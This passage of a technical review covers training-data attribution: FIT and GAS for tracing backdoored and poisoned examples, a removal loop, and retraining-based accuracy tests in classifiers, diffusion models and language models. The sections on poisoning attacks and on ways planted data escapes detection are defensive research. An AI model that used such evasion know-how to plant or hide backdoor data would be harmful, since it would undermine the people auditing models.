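To compare inputs, FIT puts the scores on a common scale by subtracting the median and dividing by Q, an estimator of spread introduced by Rousseeuw and Croux. The median and Q remain usable even if almost half of the scores are outliers, while the mean and standard deviation would work poorly because the planted examples distort both. To compute Q, FIT takes the differences between all pairs of scores, finds the value that about a quarter of them fall below, and multiplies it by about 2.22. For normally distributed data, the result is close to the standard deviation.

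Suppose seven training examples have GAS scores of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.90 and 0.95 for some input. The mean is 0.28 and the standard deviation is 0.41, so the top score is only 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. The median is 0.03, and Q is 2.22 × 0.02, or about 0.044. The top score is therefore about 21 times Q above the median and the second about 20 times Q, while the third is less than one Q above it.

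FIT then ranks the inputs by their κth-highest standardised score, which measures how heavy each input's upper tail is. Hammoudeh and Lowd set κ to 10 for three of the attacks and to 2 for image poisoning. With κ = 10, an input needs at least ten unusually influential training examples to rank highly, so one or two odd examples can't make it look like a target. The exact value of κ mattered little in two of the attacks. For text poisoning, varying it from 1 to 25 changed the AUPRC for finding targets by about 2 per cent at most.

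When there are more than two classes, it generally helps to standardise the scores using only training examples with the input's predicted label, and to compare the input only with other inputs with the same predicted label. Different classes can have different patterns of influence even without an attack.

The next table shows how well FIT found the targets. As a baseline, Hammoudeh and Lowd ranked the inputs by their distance from nearby training examples in the network's final hidden layer.

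| Attack | Targets | Other inputs | FIT with GAS | FIT with GAS-L | Distance baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 10 | 220 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.08 |
| Image backdoor | 35 | 250 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Text poisoning | 1 | 125 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Image poisoning | 1 | 450 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.004 |

When there is only one target, the AUPRC is one divided by its rank, so a target in second place scores 0.5. GAS therefore usually ranked the target in the image-poisoning attack at or near the top. GAS-L did much worse at finding this target, even though its AUPRC for finding the planted pictures was only slightly lower than GAS's. Apparently, ranking the training data a little less accurately can make a target much harder to spot. The distance baseline found most of the pixel triggers but failed on the other three attacks.

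These are strong results for sets of a few hundred inputs. A deployed classifier may process millions, and a target that ranks above 450 ordinary inputs might not rank above a million. In the image-backdoor test, about one input in eight was a target, a much higher share than a defender would normally expect.

Computing time also limits how many inputs a defender can check. On a K80, a graphics card from 2014, GAS took 6.7 hours to score the training data for one input in the image-poisoning test. Processing 135 inputs together reduced this to 35 minutes per input, because the inputs could share the training gradients. At that rate, analysing all 451 inputs takes about 11 days on one card, though newer cards are much faster. For larger models, Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest ranking all the inputs with a single checkpoint, then using every checkpoint on the top tenth. They used this shortcut on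 the text attack and saw no meaningful loss of accuracy.

### Removing the poison

In many defences, the defender removes suspicious training data without knowing how much to remove. Removing too little leaves the attack working, and removing too much makes the model less accurate. A defender who knows a target input can stop once the model no longer misclassifies it.

The removal loop scores every training example for the target, standardises the scores as before and deletes the examples above a cutoff. It then retrains the model from its original starting parameters. If the model still misclassifies the target, the loop repeats with new scores, gradually lowering the cutoff. For the speech attack, the cutoff started at 3 and fell by 0.25 after every four rounds. A slower reduction preserves more clean data but requires more retraining.

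The next table gives the results with GAS. The success rates cover all the attack's targets, although the loop used only one of them.

| Attack | Planted examples removed | Clean examples removed | Success rate before and after | Change in test accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 98.4% | 0.07% | 100% → 4.7% | 0.0 |
| Image backdoor | 87.6% | 0.50% | 90.5% → 11.9% | −0.1 |
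| Text poisoning | 99.6% | 0.02% | one target only | +0.2 |
| Image poisoning | 65.1% | 0.02% | one target only | 0.0 |

The loop deleted about 2 clean recordings, 49 clean pictures in the backdoor test, 13 clean reviews and 5 clean pictures in the poisoning test. Hammoudeh and Lowd report an attack success rate of zero on the analysed target in every case, but this is guaranteed because the loop continues until the prediction changes. The drop in the success rate across all targets is much better evidence that the loop removed the cause of the errors. With GAS-L, that rate fell to 6.5 per cent for the speech backdoor and 6.7 per cent for the image backdoor.

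The stopping rule also explains why a third of the planted pictures remained after the image-poisoning attack. When the targets were frogs, GAS had an AUPRC of 0.96, its best result for this attack, yet the loop removed only 36 per cent of the planted pictures. This was the least reliable version of the attack, with an original success rate of 60 per cent, so deleting a few pictures was probably enough to stop it. The remaining pictures might still affect another model, or the same model trained with a different random seed. Someone who wants a clean dataset should therefore inspect further down the ranking than the loop does.

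Because the loop measures only influence on the target, it tends to keep unusual clean examples that help with other inputs. Methods that delete every outlier could remove these too. The Deep k-NN paper reports that its method removed 4.3 per cent of the clean data on the same image-poisoning attack, compared with 0.02 per cent for GAS.

If the loop starts from an input that the model classified correctly, it deletes data until the prediction becomes wrong. Hammoudeh and Lowd deliberately caused this with the image backdoor. Using GAS, the loop deleted between 34 and 51 per cent of the clean data, and test accuracy dropped by 12 to 21 percentage points. A person can prevent this by checking the input's true label before any deletion starts. Capping how much the loop may delete without human review would also limit the damage.

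### Attacks that can escape

FIT can detect an attack only if the defender analyses an affected input, either because it is already under suspicion or because it is in the set the defender checks. Any input with the trigger can reveal a backdoor, but a poisoning attack on a single input may be detectable only through that input.

An attack with fewer than κ planted examples is also much harder to detect, because too few scores lie in the upper tail. A defender can choose a smaller κ, but then a few unusual clean examples can make an ordinary input look suspicious. Small attacks often failed in these experiments. The text attack did not work consistently with fewer than 10 planted reviews, and the image backdoor needed at least 100 planted pictures to succeed half the time. An attack might need fewer planted examples if the input is already hard for the model to classify.

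Planted examples that make up a large share of the data, such as 10 per cent, may be too common to stand out as outliers. This mainly makes it harder to find the target. When Hammoudeh and Lowd planted 1,000 backdoored pictures among 10,000 and supplied the target, GAS ranked even the least influential tenth of them highly.

Between these extremes, results were fairly stable. With 10 to 30 planted recordings, the AUPRC of GAS on the speech backdoor stayed between 0.97 and 0.99. On image poisoning it varied from 0.73 to 0.91, with no steady trend as the number of planted pictures rose from 40 to 400. The image backdoor was easier to trace when more of the data was planted, with an AUPRC of 0.85 at 1 per cent and 0.98 at 5 per cent. All these figures come from attacks that succeeded at least half the time.

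Planted examples can also escape detection if they change the prediction without appearing more influential than clean data. In Hammoudeh and Lowd's own tests, attackers who knew about the defence and tried to evade it lowered the AUPRC of GAS by about 6 to 7 per cent on average. Other attackers might hide the planted examples' influence better, and the result may depend on the model and dataset.

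### More recent tests

A 2026 backdoor test in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* gives less favourable results for influence-based tracing in general. The test uses a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on data that included 500 planted pictures, 50 from each class. The trigger makes the model assign a picture to the next class in a fixed order, so an airplane, for example, is labelled a car. The attack worked almost every time and left accuracy on clean pictures unchanged.

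For each test picture with the trigger, only some of the 500 planted pictures count as correct answers, so a method has to do more than recognise the trigger. The paper's own method, which scores training examples by how much information would be lost without them, found almost all the correct pictures. The influence-based methods in the comparison had much lower recall. This agrees with Hammoudeh and Lowd's finding that standard influence scores often miss planted data. It does not confirm their near-perfect results with GAS, but one test with a different attack and a different definition of success isn't enough to overturn them.

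*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) applies attribution to the related problem of recognising suspicious inputs. Its image experiments cover seven attacks from BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoor attacks and defences. Some of these attacks warp the picture slightly or use a different trigger for each picture, and Hammoudeh and Lowd tested neither kind. Unlike FIT, the method needs trusted data that the model has not trained on. The experiments use part of the test data for this, but a defender who has only one dataset of uncertain origin may find trusted data hard to obtain.

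They also found errors in BackdoorBench's published results. For three attacks on one dataset, the reported accuracy and success rates were identical whether the attacker had poisoned 0.1 or 1 per cent of the training data. Anyone comparing defences should therefore check that the attacks work as reported before relying on the leaderboard.

Success on classifiers also does not guarantee success on generative language models. In these models, *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) reports that gradient-based methods were poor at finding backdoor data that closely resembled clean data, and *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) reports that gradient similarity had recall only slightly to moderately above chance.

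Even among classifiers, the type of planted data can affect which method looks best. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, caution that tests based on tasks such as finding poison may depend on the details of the task. For example, in Hammoudeh and Lowd's results, influence functions outperformed TracInCP on the speech backdoor but almost completely failed on text. GAS did well on all four attacks, but each involved a group of examples that pushed the model towards the same wrong answer. A correct prediction may instead depend on many different examples that each contribute a little, and GAS's success with planted groups is weaker evidence that it can find those.

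## Tests against retraining without the data

Researchers can also test attribution scores without planting anything in the data. They remove some training examples, retrain the model, and compare the actual change in its output with the change predicted from the scores. This works for any prediction, including correct ones. It is stricter than searching for poisoned examples, where a method succeeds if it ranks a distinctive group of examples above the rest, even if its scores don't predict how removing those examples would change the model.

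### What to remove and how to measure the change

The leave-one-out effect is the change in test loss when a model is retrained without one example. In a neural network, this change depends on the random seed, so Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) describe an expected leave-one-out effect in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*. This is the difference between the average output over many seeds with the example and the average without it.

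Another version repeats a training run with the same starting parameters and the same minibatches in the same order, but leaves one example's gradient out of one chosen step. The effect is the final test loss of the altered run minus that of the original. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, call this the trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect and trace the idea to Hara, Nitanda and Maehara. An example used three times in training has three such effects.

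The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests how well attribution scores predict the outputs of models trained on random subsets of the data. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) proposed it to provide a measure that does not depend on a particular task, such as finding label errors. The prediction for a subset is the sum of its examples' scores. Suppose training examples 1 to 4 have scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 for some output. The predictions for the subsets {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 4} and {3, 4} are then 7, 6, 4 and 3. If models trained on these subsets give outputs of 2.1, 2.3, 1.5 and 1.2, only the top two are in the wrong order, and the rank correlation between predictions and outputs is 0.8. The LDS is the average of these correlations over many test inputs.

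The subsets usually contain half of the data, which changes how much credit duplicates should get. Either of two identical examples can have a leave-one-out effect of zero, because the other copy remains. In a random half of the data, however, the other copy is missing about half the time, and then the remaining copy produces the whole effect. Each copy therefore has an average effect of half the total, and a method that gives both a score of zero does worse on the test.

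The LDS takes a lot of computation. Bae and colleagues used 100 subsets per task and trained 5 to 100 networks on each, with different seeds, which came to 2,000 networks for CIFAR-10. In a more direct test, they took 100 correctly classified test inputs, removed the strongest proponents a given method found for each, retrained the model, and checked whether it misclassified the input. This can require 1,800 training runs for each method on each task.

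### TracIn's results

Park and colleagues compared attribution methods on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and on the language model BERT, fine-tuned to classify whether a sentence answers a question. TRAK took about as long to compute as TracIn and predicted the outputs of retrained models much better. Adding epochs to TracIn's sum did little to close the gap. TRAK did about as well as datamodels, a method that fits the scores directly to the outputs of many thousands of retrained models, and was 100 to 1,000 times faster.

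Park and colleagues also cite Hammoudeh and Lowd's gradient-agreement method as one of several heuristics that failed to make meaningful predictions about retraining in these experiments. So although normalised gradients find planted reviews almost perfectly, they are a poor guide to how a model would respond to different training data. Both results are possible because a normalised score ignores how far a step on an example moves the model.

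Bae and colleagues gave TracIn favourable conditions by using the TracInCP formula with full gradients instead of random projections and with six checkpoints from each training run. One task used a three-layer network trained for 20 epochs on about a tenth of FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. The table shows the LDS for scores from one training run and for scores averaged over ten runs.

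| Method | One run | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of the last hidden layer | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |

TracIn did better than TRAK with one run, and an investigator usually has only one. More runs improved TRAK a lot but TracIn hardly at all. Averaging over runs reduces random errors but not systematic ones, so most of TracIn's error on this task was probably systematic. An LDS of 0.2 means TracIn's scores carry some information about the results of retraining, but too little to predict the result for a particular subset with any confidence.

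Influence functions generally did better than TracIn on networks trained close to convergence, but TracIn did better when Bae and colleagues stopped training early. In the early-stopping test, they trained for only three epochs on two datasets in which 30 per cent of the labels or target values were wrong, and gave TracIn a checkpoint from the end of each epoch. Unlike influence functions, TracIn does not assume convergence. SOURCE did best in both situations. Bae and colleagues developed it to account for the effect of later training, which TracIn leaves out.

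### How later steps change an effect

Removing an example from a training step slightly changes the resulting parameters, so every later step starts from different parameters. The removal effect is the difference that remains at the end of training.

Suppose training takes *m* steps, each on one example, and a researcher skips the use of example *z* at step *s*. Right after that step, the altered parameters differ from the original ones by ηₛ∇ℓ(*w*ₛ, *z*), the move that didn't happen. At a later step *t*, a small difference *d* in the parameters changes the gradient by about *H*ₜ*d*, where *H*ₜ is the Hessian of the loss on that step's data. The step subtracts the learning rate times the gradient, so the difference becomes *d* − ηₜ*H*ₜ*d*, or (*I* − ηₜ*H*ₜ)*d*, where *I* is the identity matrix. Repeating this for every later step gives the SGD-influence formula of Hara, Nitanda and Maehara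 for the change in the final test loss:

ηₛ ∇ℓ(*w*ₘ, *z*′) · [(*I* − ηₘ₋₁*H*ₘ₋₁) × … × (*I* − ηₛ₊₁*H*ₛ₊₁)] ∇ℓ(*w*ₛ, *z*).

TracIn's term for the same step is ηₛ∇ℓ(*w*ₛ, *z*′) · ∇ℓ(*w*ₛ, *z*). It omits the product over later steps and uses the test gradient at step *s* instead of the one at the end of training.

The product can have a large effect. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, each later step multiplies the difference by 0.9, so only 0.5 per cent remains after 50 steps. With a curvature of 0.01, 95 per cent remains after 50 steps. Where the curvature is negative, as it can be in a neural network, the factor is greater than 1 and the difference grows. TracIn's score for an example is therefore wrong by a factor that depends on when training used the example and which parameters it moved.

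The two-parameter model with the clean example A and eleven copies of the poisoned example P shows how much the two measures can differ. Training takes 2 steps on A and 22 on P at a learning rate of 0.1. If it begins and ends with a step on P, TracIn attributes a fall in test loss of about 0.1 to the first step and about 0.0008 to the last. But skipping any one of the 22 steps has the same effect on the final model, because the second parameter takes 21 steps towards its target instead of 22. If the skipped step comes early, the later steps are larger and make up most of the difference. The table shows the final test loss, with the attacker's label, when training leaves something out.

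| Left out | Final test loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00183 | |
| One step on P | 0.00255 | 0.00072 |
| One step on A | 0.00308 | 0.00125 |
| One copy of P | 0.00349 | 0.00166 |
| A | 0.00485 | 0.00302 |
| All eleven copies of P | 0.463 | 0.461 |

TracIn's value for the last step on P is close to the true effect because no training follows that step. Its value for the first step is more than 100 times too large. Single removals would also mislead an investigator, because removing A raises the test loss more than removing one copy of P, even though the copies of P together produce almost the entire output. A method that predicted leave-one-out effects perfectly would therefore rank A, the clean example, first.

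### SOURCE

Evaluating the product for a real network requires the parameters and a Hessian from every training step. SOURCE replaces them with averages. It divides the training run into a few segments (three in most of Bae and colleagues' experiments) and treats the average gradients and the Hessian as constant within each segment. It estimates both from the segment's checkpoints, using an approximate Hessian.

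Over a segment of *K* steps with learning rate η, an initial difference in the parameters shrinks to about exp(−η*K*σ) of its size in a direction with curvature σ. With η = 0.1 and *K* = 100, training erases almost all of the difference where the curvature is 1 and keeps about 90 per cent where it is 0.01. For training within the segment, SOURCE multiplies the example's average gradient in each direction by (1 − exp(−η*K*σ))/σ, which is 9.5 when the curvature is 0.01 and 1 when it is 1. A sum that ignores later training, as TracIn's does, in effect uses a weight of η*K* = 10 in every direction, which is nearly right where the curvature is 0.01 but ten times too large where it is 1.

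In steep directions the weight is close to 1/σ, the same weight the inverse Hessian gives in an influence function. Bae and colleagues show that an influence function with damping is roughly SOURCE with a single segment. Their derivation also sets the damping constant to 1/(η*K*), which users otherwise have to choose by trial and error.

With one training run, SOURCE had a higher LDS than the other methods on every task tested. When averaged over ten runs, it had the highest LDS on all tasks except CIFAR-10. It was also better at finding examples whose removal changed a prediction. With *C* checkpoints, SOURCE takes about *C* times the computation of an influence function that uses the same approximate Hessian. A faster variant averages the parameters within each segment first, which reduces the factor from *C* to the number of segments.

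Segments also help when training has several stages. Bae and colleagues trained a network on one image dataset and then on another, and estimated how examples from the first affected the final model. An influence function has to pool both datasets as if the final parameters were optimal for all the data. SOURCE computes the effect within the first stage and then shrinks it according to the curvature in the second, and it outperformed the other methods here too.

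### Accounting for the optimiser

SGD-influence assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with AdamW. With AdamW, skipping one example's gradient also changes the momentum and scaling of later updates, which SGD-influence doesn't account for. Deng and colleagues derive AdamW-influence, which tracks how skipping the example changes the parameters and both of AdamW's running averages through every later step.

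The experiments tested both formulas by skipping a single use of a training example and repeating the rest of the run. They did this for 50 randomly chosen training examples with the two language models and for 200 with the two small digit classifiers. The results were scored by the rank correlation between the estimated and actual effects, averaged over several hundred test inputs. The experiments cover SGD-influence but do not measure TracInCP's accuracy. The table shows some of the results for models trained with AdamW.

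| Model | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 10⁻³ | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 10⁻⁵ | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 10⁻³ | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 10⁻⁵ | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
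| Llama 3.2-1B | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Accounting for AdamW roughly doubled the correlation for both language models at the learning rates where the method worked best. The largest relative gain was for the convolutional network at a learning rate of 10⁻³, where the correlation rose sixfold to 0.090, which is still too low to be useful.

Deng and colleagues also trained the digit classifiers with plain gradient descent, and the result reversed. For the fully connected network at a learning rate of 10⁻³, SGD-influence had a correlation of 0.707 and AdamW-influence only 0.047. AdamW-influence therefore did better under AdamW because it matched the optimiser, not because it is a better formula in general. This is also a problem for TracInCP, whose practical form Pruthi and colleagues expected to stay the same under other optimisers. Correcting its gradients for AdamW would fix only part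 of the mismatch, because TracInCP also leaves out later training.

AdamW-influence needs about three times the memory and computation of SGD-influence. It also can't use random projection, because AdamW scales each parameter separately and projection mixes the parameters. Deng and colleagues instead kept a random subset of the parameters and, for the language models, averaged the scores over ten subsets.

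### Learning rate and remaining training

Even with the right optimiser, the formula treats the effect of a small difference in the parameters as proportional to its size. Each later step adds an error because the loss is curved in ways that a single Hessian does not capture. These errors are larger at higher learning rates, and more of them accumulate when more of the run remains. Deng and colleagues compared three learning rates on the digit classifiers. At all three, AdamW-influence ranked the examples in a minibatch almost perfectly when the minibatch was used near the end of training. The ranking was worse for earlier minibatches, especially at high learning rates.

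With GPT-2, longer training lowered the correlation more at the higher learning rate. Training on 512 texts of 256 tokens, in minibatches of 32 for three epochs, took 48 steps. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the correlation was 0.672. Doubling the number of texts doubled the run to 96 steps and lowered the correlation to 0.327. At 10⁻⁵, the same change lowered it only from 0.810 to 0.785.

These runs were very short. The Llama model trained on 512 examples in minibatches of 8, for 64 steps. The learning rate was supposed to rise over the first 100 steps, so training ended before it reached the stated value. The correlation of 0.276 at the highest rate therefore comes from a run that was shorter and gentler than ordinary fine-tuning, which often takes thousands of steps. The results give little reason to expect accurate estimates for examples from early in a long run.

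Deng and colleagues derive a way to estimate each example's error without retraining. On the digit classifiers, the rank correlation between the estimated and actual errors was between 0.83 and 0.89. An investigator could use the estimates to tell which scores to distrust, although nobody has yet shown that the method works for language models.

Looking only a few steps ahead can work better than following an effect to the end of training. In one experiment, half of each small batch of candidate examples was chosen during training according to how much each example would reduce the loss on held-out data some steps later. On MNIST, the best distance was 5 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻², 10 steps at 10⁻³ and 25 steps at 10⁻⁴. Looking a few steps ahead is useful for selecting data, where the aim is to make the next stretch of training go well. Explaining the finished model requires following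 the effect to the end of the run, however large the error becomes.

In the same experiments, Deng and colleagues compared AdamW-influence with TracIn. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B on data that each method had selected from Tulu 3, a collection of instructions and answers, and measured perplexity on questions in various languages. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better. When the methods scored the data after a complete training run and selected half of it, perplexity was 2.15 with TracIn's selection and 1.96 with AdamW-influence's. TracIn did worse in all eight comparisons of this kind, though with LoRA the differences were often within the margin of error. These comparisons tested data selection, so they are only indirect evidence about how well the methods trace single outputs.

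### Exact derivatives and their cost

Instead of approximating the product, one can differentiate through the entire training run, which researchers call unrolling. This method treats training as a function that takes a weight for each example and returns the final test loss. It starts from the test gradient at the end of training and works backwards through the steps to find how a small change in each example's weight would change the loss. MAGIC, which Ilyas and Engstrom introduced in 2025, uses this approach.

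The backward calculation needs the state of training at every step. For a model with a billion parameters, the parameters and AdamW's two running averages take up 12 gigabytes at four bytes per number, so storing 10,000 steps would take 120 terabytes. In 2024, Bae and colleagues knew of no exact unrolling on a model with more than 300,000 parameters. A program can use less storage by saving every hundredth state and recomputing the steps in between when it needs them. It then holds about 200 states at a time, or 2.4 terabytes, but has to repeat the training run once. The repeated steps must match the original ones, which requires control over every source of randomness.

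Exact unrolling scores all the training examples for one test input in a single backward calculation. The calculation must be repeated for each new test input, because the gradient at the end of training is different. TracInCP can reuse stored training gradients for any number of test inputs. Exact unrolling is therefore better suited to a few important outputs than to routine screening.

Using the derivative to predict a removal is an approximation, even if the derivative is exact. The derivative gives the effect of reducing an example's weight very slightly, and the prediction assumes that the effect keeps growing at the same rate until the weight reaches zero. This assumption can fail over a long run, which may be one reason why MAGIC's near-perfect scores over 100 steps in *MathaMAGICal* fell to about 0.2 over a complete training run of a smaller model.

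### Whether the true effect is stable

A low score in these tests can also reflect noise in the measured effects. According to Bae and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found that random variation between training runs is often larger than the effect of removing one example. This noise affected Bae and colleagues' own experiments, where the LDS dropped sharply for every method they tested, including SOURCE, when each subset left out just one training example instead of half the data.

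Suppose removing an example raises the test loss by 0.001, and the loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.02. To measure the effect with a standard error half its size, a researcher would have to train about 3,200 networks with the example and 3,200 without it.

Noise also limits the scores for larger subsets. If half of the variance in the measured outputs is noise, even perfect predictions would correlate with them at only about 0.71. Bae and colleagues found that the LDS of several methods rose when they trained more networks per subset, even though the attribution scores did not change. LDS values are therefore hard to compare between studies with different numbers of retrained networks per subset.

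Skipping one use of a training example in a fixed run avoids most of this noise, because the seed and the order of the data stay the same. Deng and colleagues found that the remaining noise, from sources such as rounding errors and unpredictable behaviour of graphics processors, was small. But the result of skipping a use applies only to that run, and the rankings in *MathaMAGICal* hardly carried over to other seeds.

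The choice between the two effects depends on the purpose. Someone investigating a suspicious output wants to know what happened in the run that produced this model, even if another seed would have given a different result. Someone deciding what to delete before training a new model needs the average over seeds, because they can't know how the next run will go.

### Attribution decay in image generators

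The effect of a single example may also become negligible as the dataset grows. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, studied this in diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. They asked how much each generated picture would change if one unit of training data had been missing, where a unit was a single image, all images of one person, or all images by one artist. They call the largest change from any such removal the counterfactual radius. A small radius means that no single unit made much difference to the picture.

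Retraining a model for every removal would have taken far too much compute, so Dai and Gifford used a method they had introduced in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024). They trained several small diffusion models on different parts of the data and averaged their predictions. To remove an image, they switched off every model trained on it.

Each image is assigned to a different combination of components, so removing one image never completely removes another. With four components, for example, there are six possible pairs. If an image was assigned to components 1 and 2, switching them off leaves components 3 and 4, and every other image was assigned to at least one of those. Twenty components give 184,756 different groups of ten, more than enough for the largest dataset in the study.

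Dai and Gifford trained 24 such ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections. The average radius fell as the training set grew, which they call attribution decay. The decline roughly followed a power law, whether they compared pictures pixel by pixel or with a model that measures similarity of content. The power law explained 85 per cent of the variance for pixels and 59 per cent for content. The radius also shrank when a unit was a person or an artist.

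Dai and Gifford checked whether the radius falls with more data only because each removal is then a smaller share of the dataset. They divided the MNIST digits into 96 units and removed one unit at a time, whatever the size of the training set, and the radius still fell. To check whether the ensembles were the cause, they trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models on MNIST, two on complete sets of 256 and 1,024 images and one for each possible removal. The radius was again smaller with more data. This second check covers only small datasets, and the results for more than 100,000 images depend on the ensembles.

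Dai and Gifford also tested attribution by similarity, which credits a generated picture to the most similar training image. They generated the picture again from the same random noise, using a model trained without the credited unit. If the new picture was still most similar to that unit, the original attribution was probably wrong. After correcting for chance, they found that such false attributions became more common as the training set grew. They did not test TracIn or GAS this way, but both methods also rank training examples whether or not any single example mattered.

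The meaning of a small radius is open to dispute. In WebWire's *When AI art has no author*, a press release about the study, Dai argues that a piece of data did not affect the output if removing it leaves the output unchanged. By this reasoning, neither copy of a duplicated example would affect the output. Dai and Gifford suspect that redundancy causes attribution decay. They think the features a model learns from are spread over many images, so other images can replace any one that is missing. If so, removing duplicates from the data might make outputs easier to attribute, and the decay should also occur in other kinds of models. They have not tested either prediction.

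The study also does not rule out attribution to larger groups, and Dai and Gifford point out that most attribution methods are evaluated by removing large parts of the data. *GUDA* (2026) estimates how a diffusion model would change without a whole group of images, such as those in one artistic style. It starts from the finished model and trains it briefly to unlearn the group. Individual images can still matter in large models that memorise them. Dai and Gifford cite earlier work in which models trained on about a billion images produced near-copies of training images, at a rate of around one in a million.

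## Tracing what language models say to its source

Factual statements make a good test of attribution because the training text that taught a model a fact usually contains that fact. If a model completes "Carleton College is located in the following country" with "USA", an attribution method should rank sentences that give the college's location near the top. In a fact-tracing test, researchers know which training texts state each fact, and the method has to rank those texts above all the others.

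### Facts with known sources

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues built the first quantitative benchmark for this task in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022). They found facts that a pretrained model could not predict correctly, turned them into training examples, and fine-tuned the model until it had memorised them. These examples are then the known sources of those facts.

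The first dataset, FTRACE-TREX, uses real facts from encyclopedia abstracts. Each training example is a sentence with a name blanked out, which the model learns to fill in. The dataset has about 1.56 million examples and 31,479 test questions, with an average of 83 true sources per question. The labels mostly cover literal statements. A sentence that gives Honolulu as Barack Obama's birthplace could teach a model that he was born in Hawaii, but it might not count as a source. The model may also have nearly known some of the facts from pretraining, in which case fine-tuning would add little for the gradients to reveal.

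The second dataset, FTRACE-SYNTH, avoids both problems by using invented entities and random relations between them. Each entity has four written forms, some with Arabic numerals and some with Roman ones, so a question and its source often share few words.

Akyürek and colleagues compared TracIn with a method that uses the similarity of hidden layers, and with BM25, a standard search formula. BM25 scores a text by the words it shares with the question, giving rare words more weight, and doesn't use the language model. Their version of TracIn is GAS without the learning rates. Scoring the whole training set took too much compute, so each method ranked a shortlist that contained the true sources and some distractors.

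BM25 did better than both attribution methods on the real facts, even after Akyürek and colleagues tuned the choice of checkpoints and layers and corrected TracIn's gradients for the optimiser, which improved TracIn considerably. On the invented facts, the attribution methods were much more competitive, especially when the wording varied.

A close relative of GAS does poorly here, even though GAS finds planted film reviews almost perfectly. One likely reason is that the right candidates are much harder to tell apart from the wrong ones. A planted review differs from ordinary reviews in what it teaches the model, while the sentence that states a fact has to be picked out from thousands of similar sentences about other people and places.

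*FASTTRACK* (2024) reports that TracIn tends to retrieve sentences with the same blanked-out word as the question, whatever fact they state, and to miss true sources that put the question and answer together differently. The rank-one formula for the dot product helps explain the first error. Two examples with the same missing word require similar changes to the model's output, which makes one of the formula's two factors large. BM25 also depends on wording, and its precision and recall fell sharply when the questions were paraphrased. Part of its lead in fact tracing therefore comes from questions that reuse the words of their sources.

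### Stating a fact and moving the model

A shortlist makes the task much easier. If one false candidate in a hundred outranks the true source, about three will outrank it in a shortlist with 300 distractors, but about 196,000 will in a collection of 19.6 million sentences. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, measured this effect with TRAK, using the mean reciprocal rank. This is the average, over all questions, of one divided by the rank of the first true source. If that source ranks 1st, 2nd and 10th for three questions, the score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.53. TRAK scored 0.401 with 300 distractors per question and 0.001 with all 19.6 million sentences. Chang and colleagues mainly blame the output function behind TRAK's gradients and the lack of normalisation.

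Their own method, TrackStar, works without a shortlist. They applied it to a model with 8 billion parameters that they had trained on C4, a collection of web text with 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens. TrackStar processes each passage as follows:

1. It computes the gradient of the loss for all parameters except the word embeddings.
2. It divides each entry by the typical size of that parameter's gradient, which the optimiser has already estimated during training.
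3. It projects the result to 65,536 numbers.
4. It reduces the components that are large for most examples, using an approximate Hessian.
5. It normalises the result.

The fourth step also corrects for the form of the questions. When the Hessian was computed only from training passages, the top results often resembled the question template, such as the phrase "is located in the following country". TrackStar therefore computes a large part of the Hessian from the test questions, which reduces the weight of what they have in common. TrackStar uses a single checkpoint. At four bytes per number, the projected gradients of all the C4 passages would take about 96 terabytes per checkpoint.

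Chang and colleagues checked whether the sentences a method retrieves contain a given fact, and separately tested whether training on them makes the model more likely to state it. For the second test, they trained the finished model for one step on a retrieved text and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. They averaged this rise over the ten highest-ranked texts for each of 5,415 facts.

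TrackStar was the best method in the second test and beat earlier gradient methods in both. BM25 was better at finding sentences that state the fact, but training on the sentences it found raised the probability of the answer less than training on TrackStar's picks. Many of the texts TrackStar ranked highly don't contain the fact. Some are about the same kind of relation, and others mention a common entity or a similar name, which makes the answer more likely in general. For example, a model could learn to guess a person's nationality from other people with similar names.

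The training-step test is limited as a way to explain past outputs because it measures what one more step would do to the finished model, and that step can have a small effect if the model has already learned the text well. The test also favors TrackStar over BM25, because it closely matches what a gradient score at the final checkpoint estimates. Retraining without the retrieved texts would give more direct evidence, but Chang and colleagues did not have the compute to do this for an 8-billion-parameter model.

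The two kinds of text overlapped more in larger models and after longer training. A text search is more accurate and takes less compute than a gradient method for checking whether a claim has any support in the training data. A gradient method is more useful for explaining a statement that no training text contains, such as a false nationality that the model guessed from a name.

### Evidence in a few tokens

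Yu and colleagues used their invented facts to study why gradient methods miss text that states a fact outright. In one task, the model learns made-up functions, each of which always returns the same value. The test questions use a format that doesn't appear in any of the documents that teach these functions. They varied how many documents state each fact and whether the data also contain distractors, which copy the question format but describe a different function.

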